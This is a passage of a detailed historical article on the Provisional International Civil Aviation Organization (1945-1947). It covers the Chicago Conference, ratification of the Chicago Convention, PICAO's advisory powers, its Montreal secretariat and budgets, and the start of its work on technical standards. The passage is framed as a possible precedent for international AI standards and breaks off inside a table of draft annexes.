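# The Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization, 1945 to 1947, and its use as a precedent for international AI standards

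## What was the provisional organization, and why was it created?

The Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO) was an intergovernmental body in Montreal that worked on rules and services for international flights from June 1945 to April 1947. At a conference in Chicago in late 1944, governments had agreed on the text of the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), a treaty that would set up a permanent body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The treaty needed 26 ratifications to take effect, and the delegates expected a long wait, so governments created PICAO to do the work in the meantime. ICAO, which replaced PICAO, now has 193 member states, and some proposals for governing artificial intelligence cite it as a model for setting international technical standards.

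### Why flights between countries need common rules

Each state controls the air above its own territory. Article 1 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) recognizes this "complete and exclusive sovereignty", as an earlier treaty had in 1919. An aircraft on a long route therefore passes through several legal systems, and each could in principle have its own test of whether the aircraft is fit to fly, as well as its own pilot's licence, radio procedures and code for weather reports.

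Some of these differences only waste time and money, as when an aircraft has to pass a second inspection. Others can kill people, as when two pilots approaching each other head-on have learned different rules about which way to turn. No state has sovereignty over the open ocean, so no national rulebook automatically applies to everyone there. Under Article 12 of the Chicago Convention, members undertake to keep their own flight rules as close as possible to the common ones, and the common rules apply outright over the high seas.

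The International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN) had been writing rules of this kind since 1922. It was created by the Paris Convention, which 27 states signed on 13 October 1919. According to ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention*, the treaty had eight annexes, on aircraft markings, airworthiness certificates, log books, lights and air traffic rules, crew licences, charts, weather information and customs. These annexes had the same legal force as the treaty's articles, and ICAN could amend them itself as technology changed. This was a strong power for an international body, and PICAO never had it. ICAN had expert sub-commissions and a small secretariat in Paris, with 28 staff in 1939, under Albert Roper, a French aviation expert who had helped to draft the treaty.

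ICAN's weakness was its limited membership. Thirty-seven states ratified the Paris Convention and four later withdrew, which left 33 members in 1940, out of roughly fifty sovereign countries. ICAO's *ICAN's Global prospects reduced to regionalism* lists the United States, Russia, China, Germany, Mexico and Brazil among the states outside, though most of them applied the treaty's main principles anyway. States stayed out for several reasons. ICAN was formally linked to the League of Nations, which the United States had refused to join. Russia and China were closed to international air traffic. The treaty also gave members unequal votes until 1933, and several states in the Americas preferred their own convention, agreed at Havana in 1928. ICAO describes ICAN as "in some respects a regional organization".

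Before the war this did limited harm, because airlines rarely flew from one continent to another. The war greatly expanded flying. Sand, Lyon and Pratt, in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*, describe an Allied transport command that existed only on paper in 1941 and by 1944 had 400,000 employees and 3,000 aeroplanes, which flew 600 million miles that year. Air bases, radio stations and floating weather stations had opened the North Atlantic to air traffic. ICAN had been inactive for five years, so its rules were out of date, and they did not bind the country with the strongest position in post-war aviation.

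### The Chicago Conference

On 11 September 1944 the United States invited allied and neutral governments to a conference on civil aviation, which met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December. More than 400 delegates came, about 90 of them military officers. The Soviet Union stayed away, and its news agency said this was because Spain, Portugal and Switzerland were invited.

Accounts differ on how many states took part in the Chicago conference. The New Zealand Delegation (1946), reporting on PICAO's first assembly, counted 52, while the official introduction to the conference Proceedings, which ICAO republishes, gives 54. The difference may be Denmark and Thailand, which appear at the end of the Chicago Convention's signature pages, after 52 states in alphabetical order. The threshold of 26 ratifications, half of 52, also fits the lower figure.

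The conference considered four plans, which differed mainly in how much economic power they gave the new organization. The American plan confined it to technical and consultative work. Britain wanted it to allocate routes, set fares and decide how often airlines could fly, partly to protect British airlines from American competition until they had recovered from the war. Canada's plan included similar powers but tied their use to fixed formulae. Australia and New Zealand jointly proposed that an international body should own and run the main long-distance airlines, but the responsible committee rejected this idea early on. The United States, Britain and Canada then negotiated in private almost continuously from 12 to 20 November. They produced a partial draft but did not settle their main dispute, which was over an airline's right to pick up passengers at stops along a route through several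 countries. The conference never agreed on a general formula for such commercial rights.

The technical work went much better. While the three delegations argued, a separate committee with ten subcommittees produced 188 pages of draft rules in about five weeks, covering communications, air traffic rules, licensing, airworthiness, weather information, maps, accident investigation and other technical subjects. The Proceedings introduction calls this the most striking advance in international technical collaboration ever made at a single conference. The host government published the Proceedings, which is a reason to discount that praise somewhat, but later writers mostly agree that the conference succeeded on technical matters and failed on economic ones. The speed also hurt the drafting. Sand and colleagues note that the committees consisted mostly of engineers, that a drafting committee had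 very little time to fit their texts together, and that critics have called the resulting treaty poorly drafted.

The delegates' results went into several separate documents:

- The Chicago Convention, with 96 articles, restated the basic law of international flying and served as ICAO's constitution.
- The Interim Agreement, with 17 articles, created PICAO as a technical and advisory body for at most three years.
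- The International Air Services Transit Agreement let scheduled airlines cross another member's territory, or land there to refuel, without taking on or setting down traffic. Thirty-six states had accepted it by the end of June 1947.
- The International Air Transport Agreement added commercial rights. It never had more than 17 parties, and the United States, whose own free-trade view of aviation it expressed, gave notice of withdrawal in July 1946.
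- Twelve draft annexes held the technical rules, as material for further work.

The Chicago conference also recommended a standard form for agreements between two states. Governments later used it widely to settle the commercial terms that delegates had failed to agree on for all states together.

This division let a government join the technical work while refusing the commercial terms. It was partly improvised, since the American delegation proposed separate agreements on transit and commercial rights only after the search for a single formula had failed. PICAO, by contrast, was part of the plan before anyone knew how the commercial dispute would end. The American invitation, reproduced in ICAO's *Chicago conference invitation*, already included an interim council that would supervise studies and advise governments during a transitional period, and one of the conference's four main committees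 worked only on the interim body.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A transitional period was needed because a treaty does not bind a state as soon as its delegate signs. Signing a treaty such as the Chicago Convention settles the text and signals that the government intends to join. To be bound, the government must then ratify the treaty, which means giving formal consent after whatever steps its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament. It deposits a document recording this consent with the government that keeps the treaty's records, which for the Chicago Convention is the United States. The treaty starts to bind the states that have consented on a later date, called its entry into force.

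Under Article 91 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty would take effect on the thirtieth day after the twenty-sixth state deposited its ratification. States that had not signed could join by a notice of adherence, which also counted towards the 26. Argentina joined this way. When the treaty took effect, it would bind only the states that had already deposited their documents. Each later state would be bound on the thirtieth day after its own deposit.

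The signature pages show that fourteen of the eventual signatories did not even sign until after the conference closed, from Guatemala and Norway in January 1945 to Colombia in October 1947. In its short history of itself, however, ICAO counts 52 states as having signed by the close.

The delegates had good reason to expect a delay. The Proceedings introduction says that ratification "might take as long as three years", which is also the limit the delegates set on PICAO's life. The Paris Convention had taken almost that long, from October 1919 to July 1922, with a much lower threshold of 14 ratifications, seven of which came from Britain, its dominions and India. In December 1944 the war was still going on, and many of the countries represented at Chicago were occupied.

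Governments could accept an interim agreement more quickly because they could treat it as a lesser commitment. The United States accepted the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (1944) on 8 February 1945, two months after signing it, and published it among its "international agreements other than treaties". The Chicago Convention needed the consent of the Senate, which gave it by a two-thirds vote on 25 July 1946. President Truman ratified the Convention on 6 August, and the government deposited the ratification three days later, twenty months after signing. Britain took longer, accepting the Interim Agreement on 31 May 1945 and ratifying the Convention on 1 March 1947, according to Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953).

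Ratifications came slowly at first. Poland ratified in April 1945, and only Turkey and Nicaragua followed that year. By the end of 1946 the total was 14. Twelve more states then deposited their ratifications between 6 February and 5 March 1947, seven of them on 1 March, including Britain, India, Australia and South Africa. Spain's deposit on 5 March was the twenty-sixth. The whole process had taken almost 27 months, so the delegates' guess was about right. If ICAN had carried on alone during that time, the United States would have been outside the only standing body for air navigation rules with anything like a worldwide purpose.

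### Chronology, and two common errors

This outline draws on the treaty records and on ICAO's *1945-1946*, a chapter in the organization's history of its own mail that gives the dates of PICAO's meetings. The Interim Council was PICAO's executive body, with seats for up to 21 states, and the Interim Assembly was the meeting of all PICAO members.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 1944 | The Chicago Conference ends; the Chicago Convention and the Interim Agreement open for signature |
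| 6 June 1945 | The Interim Agreement takes effect, after 26 states have accepted it, and PICAO comes into existence |
| 15 August 1945 | The Interim Council opens its first session in Montreal |
| 21 May 1946 | The Interim Assembly opens in Montreal; it closes on 7 June |
| 5 March 1947 | Spain deposits the twenty-sixth ratification of the Chicago Convention |
| 4 April 1947 | The Chicago Convention takes effect and ICAO replaces PICAO |
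| 29 April to 7 May 1947 | The Interim Council holds its eighth and last session |

The Interim Council met after ICAO had formally replaced PICAO, as the last row shows, because the governments had given it the job of calling ICAO's first Assembly. The Assembly opened on 6 May, and ICAO's own Council first met on 28 May.

PICAO's Interim Assembly met from 21 May to 7 June 1946. The US Federal Aviation Administration's history page, *The CAA, PICAO, and the Establishment of International Aviation Standards*, gives the correct days but puts the meeting in 1945. PICAO did not yet exist on 21 May 1945. The error matters a little more than most misprints because the page also says that this Assembly chose the Council that met in August 1945, when that Council had already been at work for nine months before the Assembly opened.

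ICAN kept working after PICAO began, and the Paris Convention stayed in force for its members until the Chicago Convention superseded it. Sand and colleagues could be read as saying otherwise, since they write that the new organization in fact replaced ICAN, but they do date ICAN's dissolution to 1947. ICAN held a session in London from 21 to 25 August 1945, while the Interim Council was sitting in Montreal, and adopted many changes to bring its own annexes into line with the Chicago drafts, so that the changeover would be smooth. Roper became Secretary General of PICAO and, with ICAN's permission, kept the same post there. ICAN's last session, in Dublin from 28 to 30 October 1946, arranged for its liquidation, which began when the Chicago Convention took effect on 4 April 1947 (ICAO's page on ICAN gives 7 April). Its operations closed on 31 December 1947. Until the changeover, a state such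 as Britain, which belonged to both bodies, had binding annexes from ICAN and advice from PICAO on many of the same subjects.

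## What powers did the Interim Agreement give it?

The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* gave PICAO power to advise its members but not to make law for them. Article I describes an organization "of a technical and advisory nature", but in Article XIII the members undertook in advance to apply its recommendations. How far PICAO's technical work bound them depends on how the two articles are read together.

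### Organs, votes and limits

PICAO could operate for up to three years from 6 June 1945, but it would close sooner if the Chicago Convention took effect or another conference agreed on a different arrangement. According to ICAO's *1945*, the delegates chose Canada for its seat because of the war in Europe, because they wanted work to start quickly, and because Canada was an important aviation country with strong European links.

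Every member had one vote in the Interim Assembly, which decided by simple majority. The Assembly set the budget, shared out the costs and elected the Interim Council. It could also delegate powers to the Council and take them back. Article II called for annual meetings, but according to ICAO the Assembly met only once. The Council therefore ran the organization for most of PICAO's existence.

States held their Council seats for two years. The Chicago Conference elected the first Council. The electors had to give adequate representation to the main air transport states, the states that contributed most to air navigation facilities, and any major region not otherwise represented. No representative could help run an international airline or hold a financial interest in one. A decision needed a majority of all Council members, which meant 11 votes whether 20 or 21 seats were filled. An absence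 or abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against.

The Council had to set up three committees, on air transport, on air navigation and on the Convention itself. Any member state could appoint a representative to any of them, even if it had no Council seat. The Air Transport Committee collected facts on traffic, subsidies and costs, and inherited the commercial questions that the Chicago delegates had failed to settle. The Air Navigation Committee's mandate matters most for technical standards. It was to advise on subjects from radio aids to quarantine, recommend minimum requirements and "take all possible steps to secure the application" of them, and continue preparing the technical documents for attachment to the Convention.

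PICAO had few ways to pressure its members. The Assembly could suspend the vote of a member that did not pay its share. The Council could arbitrate a dispute only if all the parties expressly asked, and its report was advisory unless they had agreed beforehand to accept the decision. PICAO had a stronger power under the separate Transit Agreement, which it administered until the Convention took effect. A party to that agreement could complain to the Council that another party's action was causing it injustice or hardship. If the other state unreasonably failed to correct this, the Assembly could suspend that state's rights under the agreement by a two-thirds vote. This sanction protected overflight and refuelling stops, but PICAO had no general way to enforce its technical recommendations.

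Under Article VII, PICAO's records and property would pass to ICAO when the Convention took effect. The article does not cover staff, a gap the Assembly filled in 1946. A member could leave PICAO at any time on six months' notice, but ICAO's founding members had to wait three years before giving notice and another year before it took effect, so none could leave before April 1951.

### How states joined

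A government could accept the Interim Agreement by sending one notice to the United States. Under Article XVII, each government whose delegate had signed told the United States whether the signature meant that it accepted the agreement and was bound by it. A state that had not signed could notify the United States of its acceptance if it belonged to the wartime United Nations, was associated with them or had stayed neutral. Australia's delegate signed at Chicago "Subject to confirmation by Australian Government", and Australia deposited its acceptance on 19 May 1945.

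Several governments attached conditions to their acceptance. The United States accepted on the understanding that its financial contributions remained subject to its constitutional processes, and Afghanistan and Egypt noted that a law would have to authorize any payment. Britain, India and New Zealand declined to treat Denmark and Thailand as parties.

PICAO's weak powers helped it start early. Erler (1964), in *The Regulatory Functions of ICAN and ICAO*, explains that because the organization was only advisory, governments could treat the Interim Agreement as an executive agreement, which an American president can conclude without the Senate's consent. Using an executive agreement was controversial in Washington. Senator Bilbo exchanged letters about it with Acting Secretary of State Grew, and the State Department published them with an article by Latchford (1945), in *Aviation. Concerning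 acceptance of aviation agreements as executive agreements*.

Bypassing the Senate could save years. According to Wagner's *The Colonial Airlines Case*, President Coolidge asked Congress in 1928 for at most $250 a year to help fund an international committee of air law experts. The request was uncontroversial, but the Senate took almost three years to pass it.

The Interim Agreement received its twenty-sixth acceptance one day short of six months after the Chicago Conference closed, while the Convention took almost 27 months to receive its twenty-sixth ratification. Acceptance was a simpler procedure than ratification, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

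Article XVI gave the states elected to the Council at the Chicago Conference a reason to accept the agreement quickly. A state that had not accepted by 7 June 1945 could not take its seat, which would stay empty until the next Assembly. A note in the American edition of the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* lists 30 acceptances received by the end of 6 June. The twenty-sixth arrived that day, so at least five governments must have accepted on the day before the deadline. All 20 states that took seats on the first Council are on the list.

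Ratification was slower than it had to be. Britain, New Zealand and several European countries still had obligations under the Paris Convention and wanted to change over on a common date, so that they could join ICAO in time to sit on its Council. The New Zealand Delegation's *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946) records that the United States strongly opposed this and wanted each state to ratify as soon as it could. The Assembly compromised by urging early ratification but asking members to deposit their documents together on 1 March 1947.

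President Truman told the Senate on 11 June 1946, when only nine states had ratified the Convention, that other governments were waiting for the United States (Truman Library, 1946). Delay also mattered less to everyone because PICAO was already at work. The dates therefore show that governments could bring a light agreement into force within six months, but not how long they would have taken to ratify the Convention if PICAO had never existed.

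### What "as rapidly as possible" required

In Article XIII, section 3, the members undertook "to apply, as rapidly as possible, in their national civil aviation practices" the recommendations of the Chicago Conference and those that would come from the Council's continuing study.

"Undertake" is a word of legal duty, and the same article uses it for the duty to file airline contracts and statistics. The most natural reading is that states owed a good-faith effort. On that reading, a government that could easily apply a recommendation and ignored it would have broken its promise. But no recommendation became law anywhere on a fixed date. Each government set its own timetable and chose whether to use a statute, a regulation or an instruction to officials. It did not have to tell PICAO if its rules differed from a recommendation, and no other state could obtain a ruling against it from the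 Council without its consent.

Article XIII is nevertheless strictly worded for an advisory body. Under Article IX, each state provided radio and weather services only "so far as it may find practicable", which left the judgement to the state. Article XIII has no such phrase, and no clause that lets a state keep a different rule because it prefers it. Members had also promised to apply recommendations that nobody had yet written, and that 11 Council members could approve over the objections of the rest.

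The New Zealand Delegation wrote that states "were obliged under Article XIII" to apply the recommendations, but it also reported that the Assembly saw no need yet to make them legally binding. Both statements can be true if states had a duty to try to apply the recommendations but were not bound to follow any particular one.

### How ICAO's standards differ

Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits states to work together to secure the highest practicable degree of uniformity, and ICAO adopts Standards and Recommended Practices to that end. Article 54 makes ICAO's Council responsible for adopting them and attaching them to the Convention as annexes. Under Article 90, two-thirds of the Council must vote for an annex. It then takes effect within three months, or later if the Council so decides, unless a majority of member states registers disapproval.

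Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately, and the Council must then inform every other state. For an amendment to an existing standard, the state has 60 days to give notice.

| | PICAO recommendation | ICAO standard |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Majority of all members (11) | Two-thirds (14 of the original 21) |
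| Can member states block it? | No | Yes, if a majority disapproves |
| Duty of each state | Apply it "as rapidly as possible" | Seek the highest practicable uniformity |
| If a state's rules differ | No procedure | The state notifies ICAO, which informs the others |
| Foreign certificates and licences | States must recognize them whatever the issuing state requires | States must recognize them if they meet the international minimum |
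| Flight rules over the high seas | No common rules with direct force | ICAO's rules apply outright |
| Disputes | The Council acts only if all parties ask | Any state concerned can go to the Council |

ICAO's standards had a practical force that PICAO's recommendations lacked, because the rules on recognising certificates changed. Under Article X of the Interim Agreement, a member had to accept other members' airworthiness certificates and crew licences, except licences that its own nationals had obtained abroad, however low the issuing state's requirements were. Under Article 33 of the Convention, a member must accept them only if those requirements meet the international minimum. A state that ignored a PICAO recommendation therefore kept its right to recognition, whereas a state that falls short of ICAO's minimum standards risks having its aircraft and crews refused abroad.

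"Binding" is still a strong word for most ICAO standards. At Chicago, Canada proposed giving the annexes the same force as the treaty, as ICAN's annexes had. Erler traces how this clause disappeared from the drafts. The technical committee had run short of time and offered its texts only for further study. It also thought safety required universal rules on some subjects, while uniformity on others was merely convenient or economical.

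The final text left states a lot of room to depart from standards. Erler lists the grounds on which the United States, in the late 1940s, considered it impracticable to apply an ICAO rule, including a lack of funds, a need for new legislation, substantial hardship for American aviation, and a higher degree of safety under existing American practice. Almost any standard a state disliked would probably fit one of these grounds.

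Erler concludes that ICAO's standards are "mere recommendations", except for the flight rules over the high seas. Other air lawyers, including Le Goff, considered them binding. The disagreement is partly about words, because Erler also holds that states have a legal duty to apply the standards in good faith and to report where they depart from them. On this view, ICAO's members had few strict obligations beyond those of PICAO's members. They did gain a right to know where another country's rules differed from the standards, which is important to a crew about to fly there.

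The definition of a standard also changed. The Interim Council had defined it as a requirement for which a high degree of uniformity was "desirable and likely to be attainable". ICAO's first Assembly replaced this with a test of what is necessary for safety or regularity, and added that member states "will conform".

### Resolution XXIII

In 1946 the Interim Assembly considered whether to make parts of PICAO's recommendations legally binding through special agreements, an idea on the agenda of its air navigation commission. It decided against this. Resolution XXIII, which the New Zealand Delegation reprints in full, calls such a step "premature" and describes application under the Interim Agreement as "a satisfactory interim procedure" given the state of international aviation at the time. The Assembly also asked the Council to look for improvements to the Convention based on states' experience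 under Article XIII. The delegation adds that states already had a duty to apply the recommendations, and that there was widespread evidence that they were doing so as far as practicable.

There was good reason to call a treaty "premature". National experts had produced the first texts in about nine months. In its next resolution, the Assembly acknowledged that states had found it hard to keep up with the meetings, and suggested that drafts should normally circulate at least 90 days before a meeting. A treaty would have locked in rules that many governments had barely had time to study. Members would also have had to accept it separately, when they were already aiming to bring the Convention into force the following spring.

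The description "satisfactory" had less support. The recommendations were at most a few months old, and the delegation gives no figures for the widespread evidence it claims. The Assembly also had some reason to doubt that a promise in Article XIII was enough, since members had sent in almost none of the traffic statistics that section 2 of the same article required.

Truman's message to the Senate, in the Truman Library, is also less favourable. Four days after the Assembly closed, he told the Senate that the safety regulations could not yet be "finished or made fully effective", and that countries and airlines were meanwhile developing their own. He was pressing for approval of the Convention, so he had good reason to stress the provisional body's weakness. His judgement is still compatible with the Assembly's, because the Assembly had called the procedure satisfactory only for the interim.

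The Assembly did not treat the state of aviation as a reason to avoid binding rules on every subject. In Resolution VI it asked the Council to identify the customs, immigration and health recommendations that might suit a binding agreement, and to prepare a draft for the next Assembly, with the aim of eventually adding it to the Convention. The Assembly did not explain in its resolutions why it treated these subjects differently. One plausible reason is that passenger lists and cargo papers do not change with each new aircraft or radio system, so governments risked less by fixing them in a treaty.

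## How did it build a secretariat from nothing?

PICAO came into existence on 6 June 1945 with no staff, offices or budget. The Interim Agreement left it to the Interim Council to appoint a Secretary General, set the staff's pay and conditions, and prepare budget estimates, but the Council had not yet met. Canada, as the host country, did the first part of this work.

### The Canadian Preparatory Committee

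On 22 June the Canadian government set up a working group, the Canadian Preparatory Committee, under Wing Commander P. A. Cumyn of its Cabinet Secretariat. ICAO records that the committee held 18 meetings in Montreal, Ottawa and Washington between 27 June and 15 August. The government lent the committee 25 staff, who worked from the Windsor Hotel in Montreal.

By the time the Interim Council opened on 15 August, the committee had prepared an agenda, administrative and financial regulations, organization charts, lists of posts, recruitment rules and a draft budget. Cumyn acted as temporary Secretary General and another Canadian took the chair. Brazil and Mexico could not get their representatives to Montreal in time for the opening. The committee's preparation allowed the Council to move quickly. It elected a President on the third day, settled who could approve appointments on 29 August,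 and adopted its rules of procedure on 30 August, the last day of the session.

Canada paid for most of the preparation. The New Zealand Delegation reprints a vote of thanks in which the Interim Assembly said that Canada had borne the committee's expenses "in substantial measure", which suggests that Canada did not pay all of them. Canada also lent most of the secretariat's furniture, which the organization used until 1949.

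This arrangement let Canada write the first draft of the rules for an organization on its own territory. But it had help from Edward Warner, an American, and Roper, the head of ICAN's secretariat. The Council then chose these two men to lead PICAO.

### Warner and Roper

Warner was vice-chairman of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that regulated American airlines, and had been in the American delegation at Chicago. AIAA's *medalist for 1949* (2024), a biographical note from the American aerospace society, traces the Chicago Conference to talks he held with British officials in England earlier in 1944. President Truman named him the American representative on the Interim Council. The Council unanimously elected him President on 17 August, although ICAO's *Edward Pearson Warner (United States)* gives the date as 15 August, the day the session opened.

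The President chaired the Council but had no vote. If the Council elected one of its own members President, that member's country appointed someone else to the seat, so the United States kept its vote. The President served for two years, and a majority of the Council could remove him at any time.

Roper had arrived in Montreal in early July at Canada's invitation. The FAA writes that Warner appointed him Secretary General, but the Interim Agreement gave that decision to the Council. Roper had done a similar job before. ICAO's *Albert Roper* describes how, after governments signed the Paris Convention in 1919, he started a series of international meetings to deal with practical problems while the treaty was being ratified. The first eleven, held in Paris, London and Brussels between 1920 and 1922, also prepared for the treaty's entry into force. During them, Roper took the title of provisional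 Secretary General of ICAN. He became its Secretary General in 1922 and held the post for 25 years.

ICAO's accounts do not explain why the Council chose the two men, beyond noting that both had played major roles at Chicago. The pairing probably also had political advantages, since Warner came from the United States, which had never joined ICAN, and ICAN's European members knew Roper well.

Because Roper kept his post at ICAN, he headed both secretariats at once, as ICAO's *The Secretary General* notes. This gave PICAO a chief administrator who knew from experience how to keep technical annexes up to date, and it put one official in charge of both sides of the changeover. PICAO's employees had to promise to regulate their conduct "with its interest alone in view", but in practice Roper's dual role carried little risk of a conflict of interest, since ICAN's members were already preparing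 to close it down.

### A Council in almost continuous session

At its first session the Interim Council decided to remain in "substantially continuous session", with short breaks so that members could consult their governments. ICAO lists the sessions that followed from this decision:

| Session | Dates | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 to 30 August 1945 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 October to 30 November 1945 | 9 |
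| 3 | 21 January to 25 February 1946 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 April to 5 June 1946 | 10 |
| 5 | 17 to 28 June 1946 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 September to 18 November 1946 | 11 |
| 7 | 7 January to 2 April 1947 | 18 |
| 8 | 29 April to 7 May 1947 | 3 |

The Council was in session for about 55 per cent of the days between August 1945 and May 1947, so "substantially continuous" somewhat overstated how much it sat. During sessions it met roughly once every five days, and one break, in the summer of 1946, lasted almost ten weeks. This was still a lot of meetings for a governing body whose members represented twenty governments.

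The Council said it did this to work effectively and promptly. Much of its work was administrative, because the new organization had no established procedures for its staff. The Council also needed close contact with governments, since only they could carry out its recommendations. A representative living in Montreal could explain a recommendation to officials at home and report their objections before the next meeting. Some states without a Council seat also kept permanent representatives on the Air Navigation and Air Transport Committees.

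Small countries found it harder to keep up. New Zealand's representative to PICAO was an air attaché, Group Captain T. W. White. At the Interim Assembly he covered both the air navigation and air transport commissions, and he turned down the vice-chairmanship of one because he had too much to do. Nobody from New Zealand attended the legal commission. Eleven of the 44 member states at the Assembly sent a single delegate to cover five commissions, while the United States sent 64 people, a quarter of all the members' delegates.

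According to a British delegate at ICAO's 1956 Assembly, the founders had planned for a Council that sat continuously and expected it to spend its early years on largely administrative tasks, such as deciding the structure of the secretariat and making arrangements with Canada (quoted in Sawicki, *Some Aspects of the Legal Status of I.C.A.O. Personnel*, 1969). Britain thought this stage was over and proposed merging the posts of President and Secretary General. It objected that a President who had to carry out ICAO's policy between sessions depended on the goodwill of a separate chief executive. PICAO had the same division. Its Secretary General ran the staff and answered to the Council as a whole, while the President acted for the Council and approved the more senior appointments.

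### Finding and keeping staff

PICAO had 85 staff in January 1946, 140 in June and 190 at the end of the year. ICAO had 250 in July 1947, three months after it took over. ICAN had needed only 28 in 1939. PICAO soon outgrew its offices on six floors of Montreal's Dominion Square Building, and in June 1946 its administrative staff began moving into the Sun Life Building nearby.

The Chicago Conference had asked PICAO to hire technical experts as soon as possible. They were to analyse and report on problems in drafting international standards, so that the work did not depend entirely on national delegates who came to Montreal for a few weeks at a time. But few countries could spare people with these skills at the end of the war. On 29 January 1946 the Interim Council decided to write to every member state about PICAO's vacancies, in the hope of recruiting from more countries.

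In another decision the Council asked governments to release their own specialists and to guarantee that anyone who joined PICAO could return to their old job with their seniority and pension rights intact. It also asked governments to advertise the posts and help recruits move to Montreal with their families. Sawicki dates this decision to 15 August 1947, but the Council held its last meeting in May of that year. 15 August is probably the date of the volume in which PICAO compiled the Council's decisions.

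The Assembly also favoured secondment, in which a government lends an official for a limited time. It thought PICAO might need its largest staff in its first years. It therefore told the Council to be cautious about creating permanent posts until it could estimate staffing needs accurately, and to find out which governments would lend suitable officers. It also asked for a trial of short training appointments, in which people sponsored by member states would gain experience in Montreal and take home a better understanding of PICAO's work.

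Secondment was a sensible answer to both the shortage of experts and the uncertainty about future needs, but it fit awkwardly with PICAO's staff regulations. These called for a "truly international civil service" and barred staff from seeking or taking instructions from any outside authority. An official who expects to return to a ministry has a reason to keep its goodwill. The regulations dealt with this by having each employee sign a declaration of loyalty to PICAO and asking member states not to influence their nationals on the staff. They also barred staff from active association with a commercial airline or any financial interest in one.

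The regulations required PICAO to choose staff on competence, character and integrity, without discrimination by sex, race, creed or nationality. The Assembly also wanted broad representation, and resolved that PICAO should recruit in reasonable proportion to each member's ability "to supply qualified personnel". This rule was practical because PICAO urgently needed radio engineers and meteorologists, but it favoured countries that already had them and gave states with little aviation of their own no claim to a fixed share of posts.

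The Council had to approve the most senior appointments, which were the Deputy Secretary General, the three Assistant Secretaries General, the Legal Counsel and the adviser on external relations and airlines. Warner approved the heads of sections and others in the higher grades. Roper appointed everyone else and reported those appointments to the Council.

The terms of employment were still incomplete in mid-1946. The Assembly asked the Council to add rules on sick leave and maternity leave, an allowance for recruits who had to keep a second household during probation, and a five-day week if feasible. The existing regulations formed part of each employee's contract, and the Council could not amend them in a way that harmed "acquired rights". ICAO dropped this phrase in 1948. Sir Frederick Tymms, who had led the drafting of its new staff code, argued that, read literally, the phrase would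 block every amendment. Sawicki finds that in most other respects PICAO's regulations strongly influenced the new code.

Income tax also caused difficulty, because some employees had to pay it on their salaries and others did not, so two people in the same job could take home different amounts. PICAO therefore deducted a sum in place of tax from the pay of those who were exempt. In June 1946 it was keeping these deductions in a separate fund while it awaited a final decision on what tax the staff owed to Canada or to their own governments. The Assembly decided that PICAO should later use this money for the benefit of employees generally, and forbade using it to reduce the budget for either of PICAO's first two financial years.

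### Budgets, shares and arrears

PICAO had to spend money before its members could vote on a budget. The Interim Agreement allowed the Council to authorize its own expenditure, so the Council adopted temporary financial regulations and asked member states for advances. In June 1946, the Assembly approved the budget for 1945-46, most of which had presumably been spent, and the estimates for 1946-47. It also authorized the Council to appoint Price Waterhouse as independent auditors.

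According to the New Zealand Delegation, the general opinion at the Assembly was that PICAO had been run efficiently. The delegation's chairman, David Wilson, knew the figures well because he had led the group that checked the 1945-46 accounts with the auditors. The delegation had much less confidence in the estimates for 1946-47, writing that it was "impossible to do more than guess at the likely expenditure", so the budget included a large contingency reserve.

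The United Nations' *Information Annex IV to Budget Estimates for the Financial Year 1949* (1948) gives PICAO's actual spending for 1946-47 as US$1,904,988. ICAO's appropriation for the following year was $2,625,000. PICAO was fairly small by the standards of the time, since the International Labour Organisation spent $3.8 million in 1947 and the Food and Agriculture Organization $4.0 million.

PICAO divided its costs among its members in proportion to the units it assigned them. New Zealand had five units in 1945-46 and objected that this was too many compared with some other countries. Wilson got the number cut to three for 1946-47, but expected the payment to fall only slightly, because PICAO planned to spend so much more. The price of a unit must therefore have risen by something like half, and by two-thirds at most. The total due from members rose faster still, because the number of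 units grew as new members joined and the Assembly raised the American share by half.

Several other states complained that they had paid too much in the first year. The Assembly left the 1945-46 shares as they were, but let the Council grant reductions to dissatisfied states if it could pay for them out of savings from that year's budget. New Zealand was satisfied with its lower share for the second year, and its delegation advised against claiming a refund for the first. Some countries thought their shares were too low for their prestige and asked to pay more.

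Roper reported to the Assembly that a few governments had paid nothing. The Assembly urged them to pay in full "forthwith", but did not name them or say how much they owed. It could have suspended their votes, but none of its 53 resolutions did so. PICAO was only a year old and wanted the same governments to ratify the Chicago Convention within months, so leniency was probably the better choice, though it left the penalty untested.

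### Languages and publications

PICAO issued its technical material in English, French and Spanish. The Assembly asked the Council to consider other important languages too, because the people who had to apply the recommendations were often technicians who might read none of the three. It also told the secretariat to translate official documents faster. In April 1946 the Council renamed its "route service conferences" as regional air navigation meetings, partly because "route service" could not be translated into French.

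PICAO also sent governments a lot of paper. It began numbering its outgoing mail in May 1946, and an envelope from 18 December bears the number 26,414. If the count started at one, the secretariat was sending about 3,500 items a month. In June the Assembly decided that member states should automatically receive only the final reports of meetings. Delegates at a meeting would get its working documents and could forward them to their governments. Other states could order documents from a monthly list.

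The *PICAO Journal*, which began in August 1945, was meant to keep member states informed about the organization's work. ICAO writes that the journal failed to do this but does not explain why. Slow publication was probably one reason, since only eight issues appeared and the last covered the nine months from September 1946 to May 1947. In November 1946 PICAO introduced a *Monthly Bulletin*, which briefly reviewed all its activities and those of other international agencies in related fields. PICAO published its technical results separately, in the reports of the expert meetings and in the recommendations.

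## How did it turn draft annexes into recommended standards?

PICAO's technical work started from the twelve Chicago draft annexes. The conference had resolved that they should be revised, and at its first session, in August 1945, the Interim Council organized groups of national experts to revise them as quickly as possible. By the time the Interim Assembly met in May 1946, PICAO had drawn up recommendations on about ten subjects.

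### The drafts and their forerunners

Nine of the twelve drafts covered subjects already in the annexes of ICAN, the older commission in Paris. The matches in the table come from ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*.

| Chicago draft | Subject | ICAN annex on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| A | Airways systems | None |
| B | Communications procedures and systems | None in force |
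| C | Rules of the air | D |
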